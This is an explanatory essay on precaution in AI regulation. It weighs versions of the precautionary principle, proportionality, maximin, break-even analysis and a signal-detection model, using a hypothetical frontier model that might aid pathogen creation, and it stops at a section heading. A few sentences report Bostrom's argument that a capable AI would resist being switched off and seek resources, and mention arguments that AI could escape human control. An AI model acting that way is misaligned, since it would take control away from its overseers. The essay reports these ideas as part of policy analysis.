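# Proportionate precaution in AI regulation: when unproven catastrophic risks justify restrictions, and what the restrictions cost

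## What is proportionate precaution?

Proportionate precaution is an approach to regulating technologies whose most serious dangers are unproven. It allows regulators to act before there is proof, but only with measures that suit their aim, restrict no more than necessary, and impose burdens that don't outweigh the protection they provide. The approach combines the precautionary principle, which concerns whether to act without proof, with the legal principle of proportionality, which concerns how far the action may go. The precautionary principle took shape in West German environmental policy in the 1970s. German courts first developed proportionality in the late nineteenth century to restrain the police.

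Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and plans to release it next month. Several biologists ask the regulator to delay the release for six months because they fear the model could help a person with little training make a dangerous pathogen. Nobody has yet done this with any AI model, the company's own tests are ambiguous, and hospitals and drug researchers are waiting for the product. If the regulator allows the release and the biologists were right, the decision is a mistaken permission, and recalling the model will not undo the harm. If the regulator delays the release and they were wrong, the decision is a mistaken restriction, and six months of benefits are lost.

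### Three versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that share one idea, that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protection against serious harm. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than twenty definitions and picks out three to show the range from mild to severe.

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", they would not use scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Wealth matters as well as cost, since states are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities". The principle does not say who bears the burden of proof. This is weak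 precaution, which permits cost-effective protection before harm is proven. Kaivanto points out that "cost-effective" is ambiguous. It may mean that a measure's benefits exceed its costs, or only that the measure is the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, which can still cost more than the protection is worth. Kaivanto adopts the first meaning. Under weak precaution, the regulator in the example could not turn the biologists away merely because the harm is unproven, but could do so if six months of delay would cost too much for the protection it provides.

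Strong precaution requires the developer to prove safety first. Its usual source is a statement that 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists adopted in Wisconsin in January 1998, reproduced in full in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They called for precautionary measures wherever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", without requiring that the harm be serious or irreversible. The proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The statement does not mention cost. This was probably deliberate, because participants complained that cost-benefit analysis gives new products the benefit of the doubt. But they also wanted the full range of alternatives examined, including no action, and it is hard to compare alternatives without considering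 their costs.

A third version sets the standard of proof as well as the burden. Kaivanto quotes a 2002 formulation by the American environmentalist Brent Blackwelder, under which authorities should prevent a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Read literally, this requires certainty, which is more than even proof beyond reasonable doubt in an American criminal court, a standard Kaivanto puts at a probability above 99% but below 100%. No maker of a general-purpose product could meet this requirement, and it takes no account of cost. The Globalist's *Risk and Precaution* challenges rules of this kind with a thought experiment set in 1850, in which no innovator may market a new technology without evidence of absolute safety. It argues that such a rule could have thwarted the inventions that raised living standards.

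That objection mostly fails against strong precaution in general, though critics often use it that way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes as a common misconception the idea that a reversed burden of proof requires absolute certainty. The proponent has to show safety up to some threshold, and the dispute is then about where to set it. European law already treats medicines, pesticides and food additives this way. Sachs (2011), a law professor who defends strong precaution, cites American toxic-substances law as evidence that the idea is more than a vague abstraction. Reversing the burden also gives developers a reason to find out whether their products are safe, whereas a developer whose product counts as safe until others prove otherwise may prefer not to look. This argument has some force for AI, since the company in the example knows far more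 about its model than the biologists do.

### The innovation principle

Industry answered with the innovation principle. Since 2013 the European Regulation & Innovation Forum, a grouping of industrial companies, has argued that whenever EU institutions consider new rules, they should fully assess and address the effect on innovation. How restrictive the principle is depends on what "address" means. It is compatible with weak precaution if officials must only count the benefits that a restriction would forgo, but it becomes a veto if they must prevent every loss to innovation. Kaivanto reports that some critics see the principle as a way for lobbyists to balance or neutralise precaution, and that EU law has no agreed definition of it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said in 2018 that it would apply the principle to any new rules on AI.

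The American policy analyst Adam Thierer has popularised permissionless innovation, the idea that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies and business models, and that society can deal with problems later, unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. He applied this to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022). He argues that developers discover a product's flaws largely by putting it to use, so a rule against trial and error also prevents them from learning how to make the product safer. He also argues that precautionary rules miss harms that nobody foresaw. Thierer would rather rely on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection, which apply after something has gone wrong.

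Thierer defines the precautionary principle as a bar on innovations until their creators prove that they will cause no theoretical harm. That is close to Blackwelder's version and far from the Rio text, and much of his criticism therefore doesn't apply to weak precaution. He also accepts the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and he names autonomous weapons as a case. Because of the "or", a harm has to meet only one of these conditions, so an engineered epidemic would qualify as catastrophic and irreversible however improbable it was. But Thierer also insists that critics prove their case with risk analysis rather than just hypothesise, and the biologists have no such proof. He and a weakly precautionary regulator therefore disagree about whether innovators or their critics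 should prevail when the evidence is weak.

Kaivanto concludes that the weak forms of both principles are compatible, because each requires officials to weigh the losses from both mistaken restrictions and mistaken permissions. The strong forms conflict because their supporters treat safety or innovation as a value that they will not trade against anything else, and no calculation can settle a dispute between two such values.

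### Proportionality as a legal test

The proportionality test in European Union law has four steps. A measure must have a legitimate aim, be suitable (capable of achieving that aim), be necessary (no less burdensome measure would work as well), and strike a reasonable balance between the interests at stake. Judges often merge the last two steps.

Preventing an epidemic is clearly a legitimate aim. It is harder to show that a six-month delay is suitable, because it protects nobody if a rival already sells a model with the same abilities, or if no one uses the time to run tests or build safeguards. The company could also argue that the delay is unnecessary because it could release the model immediately and restrict its advanced biology functions to vetted laboratories. Even if the delay is necessary, the regulator still has to weigh the lost benefits against a danger whose size nobody can state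 with confidence.

The philosopher Daniel Steel builds proportionality into the precautionary principle itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his proposal requires a precaution to be consistent, meaning that the same rule does not also forbid it, and efficient, meaning that it is the least costly of the consistent options. Consistency is the more demanding requirement. Suppose the rule is to avoid anything that might lead to an epidemic, and the delayed model would have sped up work on vaccines. The rule then forbids both delaying the model and releasing it. Steel's remedy is to require somewhat stronger evidence of danger, but only as much as it takes to remove the contradiction.

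The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives officials a detailed procedure for using the principle. It covers dangers to the environment and to human, animal and plant health, so applying its conditions to AI in general extends them by analogy. Before invoking the principle, officials must identify a potentially harmful effect, evaluate the available science and establish how uncertain it is. A minority scientific opinion counts if those who hold it are credible. Whether to act is then an "eminently political" decision, in the Commission's phrase. It depends on how much risk the society will accept, and doing nothing can be the right answer.

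If officials do act, the Commission attaches six conditions. The measure should be:

- proportional to the chosen level of protection;
- non-discriminatory, so that comparable cases get comparable treatment;
- consistent with measures already in force in similar fields;
- based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting;
- subject to review as the science develops;
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

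Several of these are less strict than they look. The examination of costs and benefits includes an economic analysis where one is feasible, but it also covers public acceptability, and the Commission holds that protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations. Measures must be reviewed, but they have no set expiry date. They stay in force while the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high, so how long they last depends on whether anyone does the research. The Commission declined to make a reversed burden of proof the general rule, and officials decide case by case, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary. A measure may not aim at zero risk, although the Commission concedes that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

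Under the first condition, the Commission measures proportionality against the level of protection a society has chosen, and that choice is political. A society that chose an extremely high level could adopt a very costly ban and still meet this condition. Only the examination of costs and benefits weighs against such a ban, so for AI regulation, proportionality must also require that a restriction not cost more than the protection is worth.

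### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists use the word "risk" more narrowly than most people do, only for cases where one knows the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. A wrong dose from a medical chatbot is a risk in this sense, because a hospital can count the errors and estimate how often they occur. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, one can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The biologists' fear is close to this. Under ignorance, one cannot even list the outcomes, and some harms from a new kind of AI system may well fall into this category.

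The difference matters because ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies each outcome by its probability, and under Knightian uncertainty there are no probabilities to use. Some philosophers turn instead to other rules, such as maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But the Rio wording does not presuppose Knightian uncertainty. Kaivanto observes that a lack of full scientific certainty is also compatible with a very spread-out probability estimate. Most real cases probably lie in between, where experts have a vague sense of the odds but would not defend a precise figure.

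Risks also differ in the kind of evidence behind them. A speculative risk is a harm that has not occurred in use but that people infer from arguments, forecasts or laboratory tests. A demonstrated risk is a harm that has occurred in use or that somebody has measured under realistic conditions. Many risks fall between the two, and an argument about how a future system might behave is near the speculative end. A model's high marks in a written virology exam would move the biologists' fear some way towards the demonstrated end. A supervised trial in which novices did markedly better at real laboratory work with the model's help would move it much further, even if nobody was harmed. Calling a risk speculative does not dismiss it or mean that it is improbable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik would let regulators act on plausible threats, meaning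 those that scientific arguments support, even when nobody can say how probable they are.

### The restrictions at issue

Delay is one of several measures a regulator can take. The table lists them roughly from lightest to heaviest, although a badly designed disclosure rule can cost more than a short delay.

| Restriction | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | A developer's freedom to keep its training and testing methods secret |
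| Incident reporting | The freedom to keep failures private |
| Testing before release | The release of models that nobody has examined for dangerous abilities |
| Mandatory safeguards | What a model will do for its users, and how easily thieves can copy it |
| Regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial) | The number of users and the length of time, while the regulator watches |
| Restricted access | Who may use the most dangerous functions |
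| Ban on a use | One application, while the model stays on the market |
| Ban on open release | Publication of a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run and alter it |
| Licensing | Any release, or any large training run, without approval in advance |
| Delay | The date of release |
| Cap on computation | The size of a training run, in floating-point operations (FLOP) |
| Halt in training | The creation of more capable models, including for study |

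Legislators can narrow most of these restrictions with a compute threshold or an if-then commitment. A compute threshold applies legal duties only above a set amount of training computation, which exempts small developers. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that a specified safeguard will apply once somebody finds a specified capability, so developers don't bear the safeguard's cost until there are signs of the danger.

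The economist Alan Randall has proposed a general form for matching such measures to the evidence. If evidence stronger than E indicates that an activity poses a threat more serious than T, the remedy should be more potent than R. Regulators then have to set the three levels in relation to one another. Randall adds that a remedy likely to produce new evidence should need less evidence to justify it. By that reasoning, the regulator could order independent tests of the company's model based on the biologists' worry alone, but would need much more evidence to order the six-month delay, unless the testing required the delay.

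## Does a possible catastrophe justify a restriction when nobody knows its probability?

The main argument for a restriction when the probability of catastrophe is unknown relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires ranking the outcomes but not knowing their probabilities. In the earlier example of a company whose new model might help somebody make a pathogen, suppose the worst result of releasing the model is an epidemic and the worst result of delaying it is the loss of six months of benefits. Maximin then favours delay, whatever the odds of an epidemic. Ignoring the odds would be absurd in most of life, so defenders of maximin limit it to special circumstances.

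### When maximin is reasonable

The American philosopher John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He thought maximin made most sense when three conditions hold together:

- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
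- the rejected options have outcomes that one could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *Ethics and climate change* (2010), uses these conditions to decide when the precautionary principle should apply. They address the common complaint that anyone could invoke precaution to stop any activity over any worry. Gardiner first made the argument in a 2006 article, with an example in which option A leads to either winning $100 or getting shot, and option B to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is the sensible choice, because an extra $50 matters little compared with being shot. If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, A might be better. Gardiner also required that the threat be realistic.

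Gardiner claimed that the resulting principle matches our intuitions about the central cases of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this, arguing that a few practices from navigation match those intuitions better and that these practices can't be ranked on a single scale of strength. Even if that is right, Gardiner's conditions can still show when maximin in particular is defensible.

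### Do the conditions hold for frontier AI?

There are no reliable probabilities for the most extreme harms. Researchers give figures in surveys, but these are personal judgements, with no past AI catastrophes to check them against. Some critics conclude that governments should not base policy on such risks. Replying to the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, Lawfare, a publication on law and security, points out that regulators in other fields have long acted on risks they could not quantify. Probabilities are easier to estimate for narrower dangers. After a few months of laboratory trials, the regulator in the example might be able to estimate a range for the probability of serious misuse, and maximin would then be harder to defend.

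An epidemic that kills millions is unacceptable, and so is human extinction. But maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, supports a restriction only if the restriction guarantees something better. A delay that binds one company guarantees very little if a competitor abroad releases an equally capable model a month later. Delaying and not delaying then have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

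Gardiner's conditions do not settle how much evidence is enough to show that a threat is realistic. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, rely largely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a highly capable system would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both would help it reach almost any goal, and that people might be unable to stop it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told California's legislators that a bill aimed at such dangers would make developers engage in "speculative fiction". Both sides could accept Gardiner's principle and still disagree about whether the threat is realistic.

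People disagree most about the condition on gains. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it confines the principle to trivial cases, and that it fails even for climate change, where prevention is very expensive. Gardiner replies that a high cost doesn't determine whether the condition is met. If a society could rule out catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent life by accumulating luxury goods two years more slowly, people could reasonably care little about the delay, even if the luxuries were worth an enormous sum.

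Some of what frontier AI offers is a luxury in this sense, such as better entertainment or quicker office work, but a treatment for a fatal disease is not. Patients who die while a restriction delays the treatment never get it. The condition therefore has to apply to a particular restriction rather than to AI as a whole. Most users would not notice if a model's advanced virology functions were confined to vetted laboratories, so maximin supports that restriction. But a decades-long worldwide halt in training would forgo gains that people care about a great deal.

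Supporters of slower development can resist this conclusion in two ways. One is to argue that delay mostly postpones the gains. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) responds to enthusiasts who count each year of delay as the loss of another galaxy that humanity could have settled. Extinction would lose all the galaxies, so reducing the risk first is prudent even by the enthusiasts' own reckoning. But the paper argues for making the risk negligible, for example below 0.001% per century, and a regulator who cannot estimate the probability cannot tell when AI has met that standard. The delay could therefore last indefinitely, in which case the gains would be lost rather than postponed.

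The other way is to hold that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is how Aldred interprets the condition on gains. This interpretation makes the condition easy to satisfy for extinction, but it also allows almost any restriction that would prevent extinction, however much people would lose from it.

### Sunstein's defence of a limited maximin

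Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, says maximin is in general a "terrible idea" for regulatory policy because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he allows four exceptions. In two, the worst case is either bad and fairly likely or unlikely but enormous. Maximin adds little in these cases because ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour eliminating the worst case. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.

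In later work on Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein considers four objections to maximin. The first is that it is trivial. A society should obviously pay a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe, but real disputes are about protection that costs far more. Sunstein uses this objection mainly to define the hard question, which is whether maximin can ever justify a large sacrifice.

Economists objected to Rawls that only somebody with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Such a person would refuse a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001% chance of something terrible, and would accept a likely bad outcome instead. Sunstein thinks this objection fails because the example supplies exact probabilities, and the case for maximin assumes there are none. But he concedes that the objection has force when the probability is known to fall within a narrow range. If regulators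 know that the chance of catastrophe is between 0.02% and 0.05%, they have no good reason to ignore how small it is.

Milton Friedman denied that Knightian uncertainty exists. He thought we can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability, which their choices reveal. Sunstein replies that a choice shows only what somebody was willing to bet. If you are made to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of 250 blue and green balls, in unknown proportions, an economist can calculate a probability from your bet, but neither of you learns anything about the urn. Sunstein sees no basis for choosing between 10% and 60% as the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

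Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range, and they can then often use break-even analysis to work out how large the benefits must be to cover the costs. Sunstein agrees, but he thinks that cases of pure uncertainty do arise and that we are living with some of them now.

He then gives an example of two options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. In this table, maximin selects the cautious option because its worst outcome, −5, is better than the other option's worst outcome, −6.

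| | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 10 | −5 |
| Bold option | 15 | −6 |

The cautious option scores 5 points less than the bold one if things go well and 1 point more if they go badly. Suppose the same events are good or bad for both options, and let *p* be the probability that things go badly. The cautious option is then worth 10 − 15*p* on average and the bold option 15 − 21*p*. The cautious option is better only when *p* exceeds 5/6, or about 83%, so a regulator who uses maximin here acts as if failure were very likely.

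If the bold option's worst outcome is −6,000 instead of −6, the cautious option is better on average whenever *p* exceeds 1 in 1,200. Maximin selects the cautious option in both versions, but a regulator with a fairly low estimate of *p* would choose it only in the second.

A rule called minimax regret gives different answers in the two versions without using probabilities. Regret is the gap between what you got and the best you could have had in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the original example, the largest possible regret is 5 points for the cautious option and 1 point for the bold one, so the rule selects the bold option. When the worst outcome is −6,000, the bold option's largest possible regret rises to 5,995, and the rule selects the cautious option. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm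 and Clarke prefer this rule for precaution because it gives some weight to forgone benefits, while Hansson defends maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case.

Sunstein proposes a rough balancing in which regulators ask how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and what they lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions without probabilities, provided they can say roughly how much worse one outcome is, not just which is worse. He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case, the options do not differ hugely in what they could gain, and the cautious choice does not bring extremely large losses. He also thinks strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe are reasonable when it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he is prepared to accept some excess precaution as a result. That tolerance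 is hard to reconcile with his warning about large losses, unless the excess precaution causes fairly small losses.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A regulator can be cautious without looking only at the worst case. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes weighting worse outcomes more heavily than their probabilities alone would, while still counting the better ones. With two outcomes, the calculation starts with the value of the worse one and adds the difference in value between the two, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting the better one. Ordinary expected value uses the probability itself as the multiplier. A cautious regulator might use its square, so that a 50% chance of the better outcome gets a weight of 25%.

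Squaring the probability of success makes the cautious option in Sunstein's original example better once the probability of failure exceeds about 59%, compared with 83% in the ordinary calculation. If the worst outcome is −6,000, the threshold falls from 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 2,400. The regulator becomes more careful, but large enough gains can still justify a risk.

Buchak also gives a moral reason for such caution. Reasonable people differ in how much weight they put on bad outcomes. When we choose for others and don't know their attitudes, she argues, we should assume that they would take a risk only if all reasonable people would. Applying this to future people affected by climate policy, she concludes that we should accept very costly limits even if the risk of disaster is fairly small. The argument extends to AI, since a release can endanger people who never agreed to it. But restrictions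 also impose risks without consent, for example on patients who might die waiting for a treatment.

The method needs probabilities, so it cannot replace maximin under pure Knightian uncertainty. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) nevertheless argues that this kind of risk-avoidance is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown probabilities. If so, the case for precaution may still hold once researchers produce usable probability estimates.

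### Does precaution forbid everything?

Restrictions have worst cases too, and lost work on vaccines and cures is only one of them. A country that restrains its own developers might let a less careful rival take the lead. Licensing rules that only a few companies can afford to meet might give those companies dangerous amounts of power. Sunstein argued in 2005 that a strong precautionary principle therefore paralyses decisions, because it forbids both regulating and failing to regulate.

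*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) extends the worry to safety measures. It describes a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would probably die instead of breaking a few bones. In the same way, safeguards might let developers build far more powerful systems before one of them fails. The argument assumes that failure is certain, which nobody has shown for AI. It is also a stronger objection to safeguards that let development continue than to a halt, which would stop systems from becoming more powerful.

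Defenders of precaution reply that the charge of paralysis depends on two unstated assumptions: that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Randall). But most versions of the principle require a serious threat, and in many historical cases the harms on the two sides were far from equal. Steel's consistency requirement, that the rule justifying a precaution must not also prohibit it, resolves many of the remaining conflicts.

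This reply works where one side's danger is clearly worse or better supported. It works less well for frontier AI when the restriction might itself lead to a catastrophe, for instance by letting a reckless rival take the lead. The philosopher Neil Manson has argued that, for all anyone knows, any precaution could end in disaster. Gardiner's requirement of realism excludes far-fetched cases, but regulators have to apply it equally to both sides. If they accept an untested argument that AI could escape human control, they cannot dismiss an equally untested argument that a restriction would let a reckless rival pull ahead and cause a catastrophe.

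### Miracles and competing catastrophes

Extraordinary gains can be as uncertain as extraordinary harms. Sunstein calls such gains "miracles" and suggests that they may be a mirror image of worst-case scenarios. Frontier AI might help end several major diseases, and nobody can assign a reliable probability to that either. When two options have similar worst cases but one has a vastly better best case, Sunstein would consider maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome. A regulator who considers unproven catastrophes but ignores unproven miracles needs a reason to treat them differently.

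One reason to give a possible catastrophe more weight than a possible enormous benefit is that a society cannot recover from extinction, whereas one that misses the benefit this year may still achieve it later. Some writers add that governments have a stronger duty not to cause harm than to do good. This argument is less convincing when the lost good is medicine, because a patient dying because a regulator delayed a treatment would see little difference between causing harm and withholding a benefit.

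Maximin also gives poor guidance when a society faces many unproven catastrophes. Sunstein imagines a society with 10, 20 or even 1,000 hazards that might be catastrophic and whose probabilities are unknown. It faces an equal number of hazards that would be extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90% chance of happening. Any of these hazards can be eliminated, but doing so is expensive. If the society followed maximin, it would spend its money on the possible catastrophes first and might run out after eliminating one. It could end up poor and still exposed to harms that were very likely to happen.

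A government with few competent inspectors has the same problem when it divides them among AI, laboratory safety and pandemic preparedness. It needs at least a rough judgement about which threats are more credible and which are easier to reduce, and maximin doesn't provide one.

### Does international law require states to act?

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They say the precautionary principle began in environmental law and spread to public health through treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and trade rules on food safety. They regard it as a general principle of international law, and they say the alarm among leading AI researchers is enough to meet its threshold of serious or irreversible damage. They then connect the principle to the human right to life, which obliges states to protect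 people from grave threats, including threats that private companies create.

The hardest step is to show that the precautionary principle requires action, rather than just permitting it. Druzin and colleagues point out that the Rio Declaration uses the mandatory word "shall". They also cite a 2011 opinion in which a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to due diligence, the duty of states to take appropriate care. That duty applied even where the evidence was insufficient, if there were "plausible indications of potential risks". In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on precaution when it found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to seriously evaluate industrial risks and to inform the public.

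Other authorities cited in the article's notes weaken the case. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment. The favourable decisions also concern pollution and industrial hazards, and no cited court has extended them to AI.

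Even if the duty exists, it seems to require much less than a ban. The cases mainly support duties to investigate plausible dangers, warn the public, take appropriate measures and cooperate with other states. A government could arguably meet them with mandatory testing and shared information about incidents. The Rio wording also limits the principle to cost-effective measures, so the legal argument still depends on what a restriction is worth.

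John McGinnis (2022), by contrast, opposes restrictions in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*. He argues that regulators could not tell which research is dangerous, partly because the dangers are neither imminent nor probable, and would therefore impede useful work. He adds that national rules might strengthen rogue states at the expense of democracies, and that an international agreement would fail because no country could reliably verify that another had stopped prohibited research. He would instead subsidise AI that does not threaten human existence, which he expects to increase knowledge of the dangers.

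His remedy requires regulators to make a distinction that he says they cannot make. If officials cannot identify dangerous research, they will also have trouble identifying safe research to subsidize, although a wasted grant does less damage than a mistaken ban. His claim that the dangers are improbable also assumes an estimate of the odds, and defenders of maximin deny that anyone has one.

The objection about verification is more serious, and Druzin and colleagues concede much of the reasoning behind it. They describe an arms race in which no company or country can risk stopping alone, and they say the barriers to building AI are falling fast. They conclude that only binding common rules can solve the problem. McGinnis disagrees, because he thinks such rules would restrain only those who choose to obey them. Who is right depends largely on whether states can detect one another's violations.

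## How can the cost of a mistaken restriction be weighed against that of a mistaken permission?

Regulators who cannot estimate how probable a catastrophe is may still be able to use break-even analysis to work out how probable it would have to be for a restriction to be worth its cost. Sunstein's example is a rule, perhaps on cybersecurity, that would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should adopt the rule even though nobody can say which part of the range is most likely, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, banning a technology would be a mistake if it would do $500 million of harm and at least $600 million of good.

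Frontier AI seldom presents such an easy case. In the earlier example, biologists asked a regulator for a six-month delay. The delay would protect nobody if the model is harmless, but its benefits could far exceed its cost if the model would otherwise have led to an epidemic. The regulator therefore needs some view of how likely an epidemic is.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the model is harmful, and let *R* be the cost of a mistaken permission divided by the cost of a mistaken restriction. If a mistaken restriction costs 1 unit, a mistaken permission costs *R* units. Restricting the model then has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and permitting it has an expected cost of *pR*. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

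*p** = 1/(1 + *R*)

The restriction is worth its cost when *p* is above this break-even probability. Suppose the delay would cost $1 billion in lost benefits and an epidemic would cost about $100 billion. *R* is then about 100, and the regulator should delay the model if the chance of harm is above roughly 1%. But *R* should count only the harm that the delay would prevent. If a rival will probably release a similar model anyway, and the delay would therefore prevent only a fifth of the damage, *R* falls to about 20 and the break-even probability rises to 4.8%.

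It is often easier to judge whether a probability is above 1% than to estimate it. Sunstein thinks regulators sometimes can't make even that judgment. The legal scholar Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, sides with Milton Friedman, because officials always have to choose, even if they choose to do nothing. On this view, a regulator who allows the release has bet that the probability of harm is below the break-even point. Sunstein's reply to Friedman, that such a bet is not evidence about the danger itself, applies here too.

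### Kaivanto's signal-detection model

The break-even formula leaves out the quality of the evidence. Regulators usually have some test results, and the tests are imperfect. To take account of this, Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding how strong an ambiguous signal must be before one acts on it. There are four possible outcomes:

| | The model is harmful | The model is harmless |
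|---|---|---|
| Regulator restricts it | Correct restriction | Mistaken restriction |
| Regulator permits it | Mistaken permission | Correct permission |

Even correct decisions have costs, since a correct restriction loses some benefits and may create new dangers. Kaivanto therefore compares each mistake with the correct decision in the same circumstances. This gives two differences, which are how much more a mistaken permission costs than a correct restriction, and how much more a mistaken restriction costs than a correct permission. *R* is the ratio of the two.

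Kaivanto illustrates the point with the international phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Side effects like these add to the harm of restricting whether or not the danger is real. They lower the numerator of *R* and raise its denominator, so *R* falls and the case for restriction weakens. A regulator can address the worry that precautions have their own worst cases by including those cases in *R*, provided somebody can estimate them.

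Suppose the evidence is a test that gives each model a danger score. Harmful models score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores follow overlapping bell curves. The measure *d′* is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. At *d′* = 0 the test is no better than tossing a coin. A randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 56% of the time at *d′* = 0.2, 76% at *d′* = 1 and 92% at *d′* = 2.

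The regulator has to choose a cutoff score, *x**, and restrict every model that scores above it. The cutoff with the lowest expected cost satisfies this rule:

*l(x*)* = [P(harmless)/P(harmful)] × [1/*R*]

Here *l* is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a score is if the model is harmful than if it is harmless. The evidence for a restriction has to be stronger when harmful models are rarer, but it can be weaker when a mistaken permission would do more harm. If the harmless models' average score is zero, the cutoff score is *x** = ln *l(x*)*/*d′* + *d′*/2.

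The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose 2% of models like this one are harmful. Before any test, the odds are then 49 to 1 that a model is harmless, and the likelihood ratio required for restriction is 49/*R*. At *R* = 100 the required ratio is 0.49, so the regulator restricts a model even when its score is about twice as likely to come from a harmless one. At *R* = 20 it is 2.45, so the score must be at least 2.45 times as likely to come from a harmful model. The table gives the shares of harmful and harmless models that the regulator would restrict.

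| Quality of the test | *R* = 100: harmless | *R* = 100: harmful | *R* = 20: harmless | *R* = 20: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d′* = 0.2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| *d′* = 1 | 58% | 89% | 8% | 35% |
| *d′* = 2 | 26% | 91% | 7% | 71% |

Of 1,000 such models, 20 would be harmful. With *d′* = 1 and *R* = 100, the regulator would restrict about 18 of them and about 573 harmless ones. With *R* = 20, it would restrict only about 80 harmless models but let 13 harmful ones through.

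When the science is weak, the decision depends almost entirely on the cost estimate. At *d′* = 0.2, the regulator almost always restricts if *R* is 100 and almost never does if *R* is 20, whatever the test shows. If the test were worthless, the answer would change at *R* = 49, so two regulators who disagreed only about whether a catastrophe would be 40 or 60 times as bad as a needless delay would adopt opposite policies. Kaivanto suggests that this can explain political polarisation. People who distrust the science treat *d′* as zero and act on their own view of the costs, so one group wants to remove every restriction and another wants to shut AI innovation down.

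Better tests reduce both kinds of mistake. With *R* at 100, increasing *d′* from 1 to 2 cuts the share of harmless models under restriction from 58% to 26%, slightly raises the share of harmful models caught, and lowers the expected cost per model by nearly half.

The model also shows why regulators should not wait for scientists' usual standard of proof. Many disciplines accept a finding only if a false alarm would occur less than 5% of the time, whatever the consequences of a mistake. With *d′* = 1, a regulator who followed that convention would restrict only 26% of harmful AI models. At *R* = 100, the expected cost would be nearly double that of the best cutoff. Kaivanto regards weak precaution as a patch for this mismatch between scientific convention and the needs of policy.

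These results apply to one restriction at a time. A six-month delay and a rule confining virology functions to vetted laboratories have different costs, so each has its own *R*. Kaivanto concludes that nobody can decide whether precaution is justified without specifying the precaution. If several restrictions pass the test, the regulator should choose the one with the highest net benefit.

### Option value

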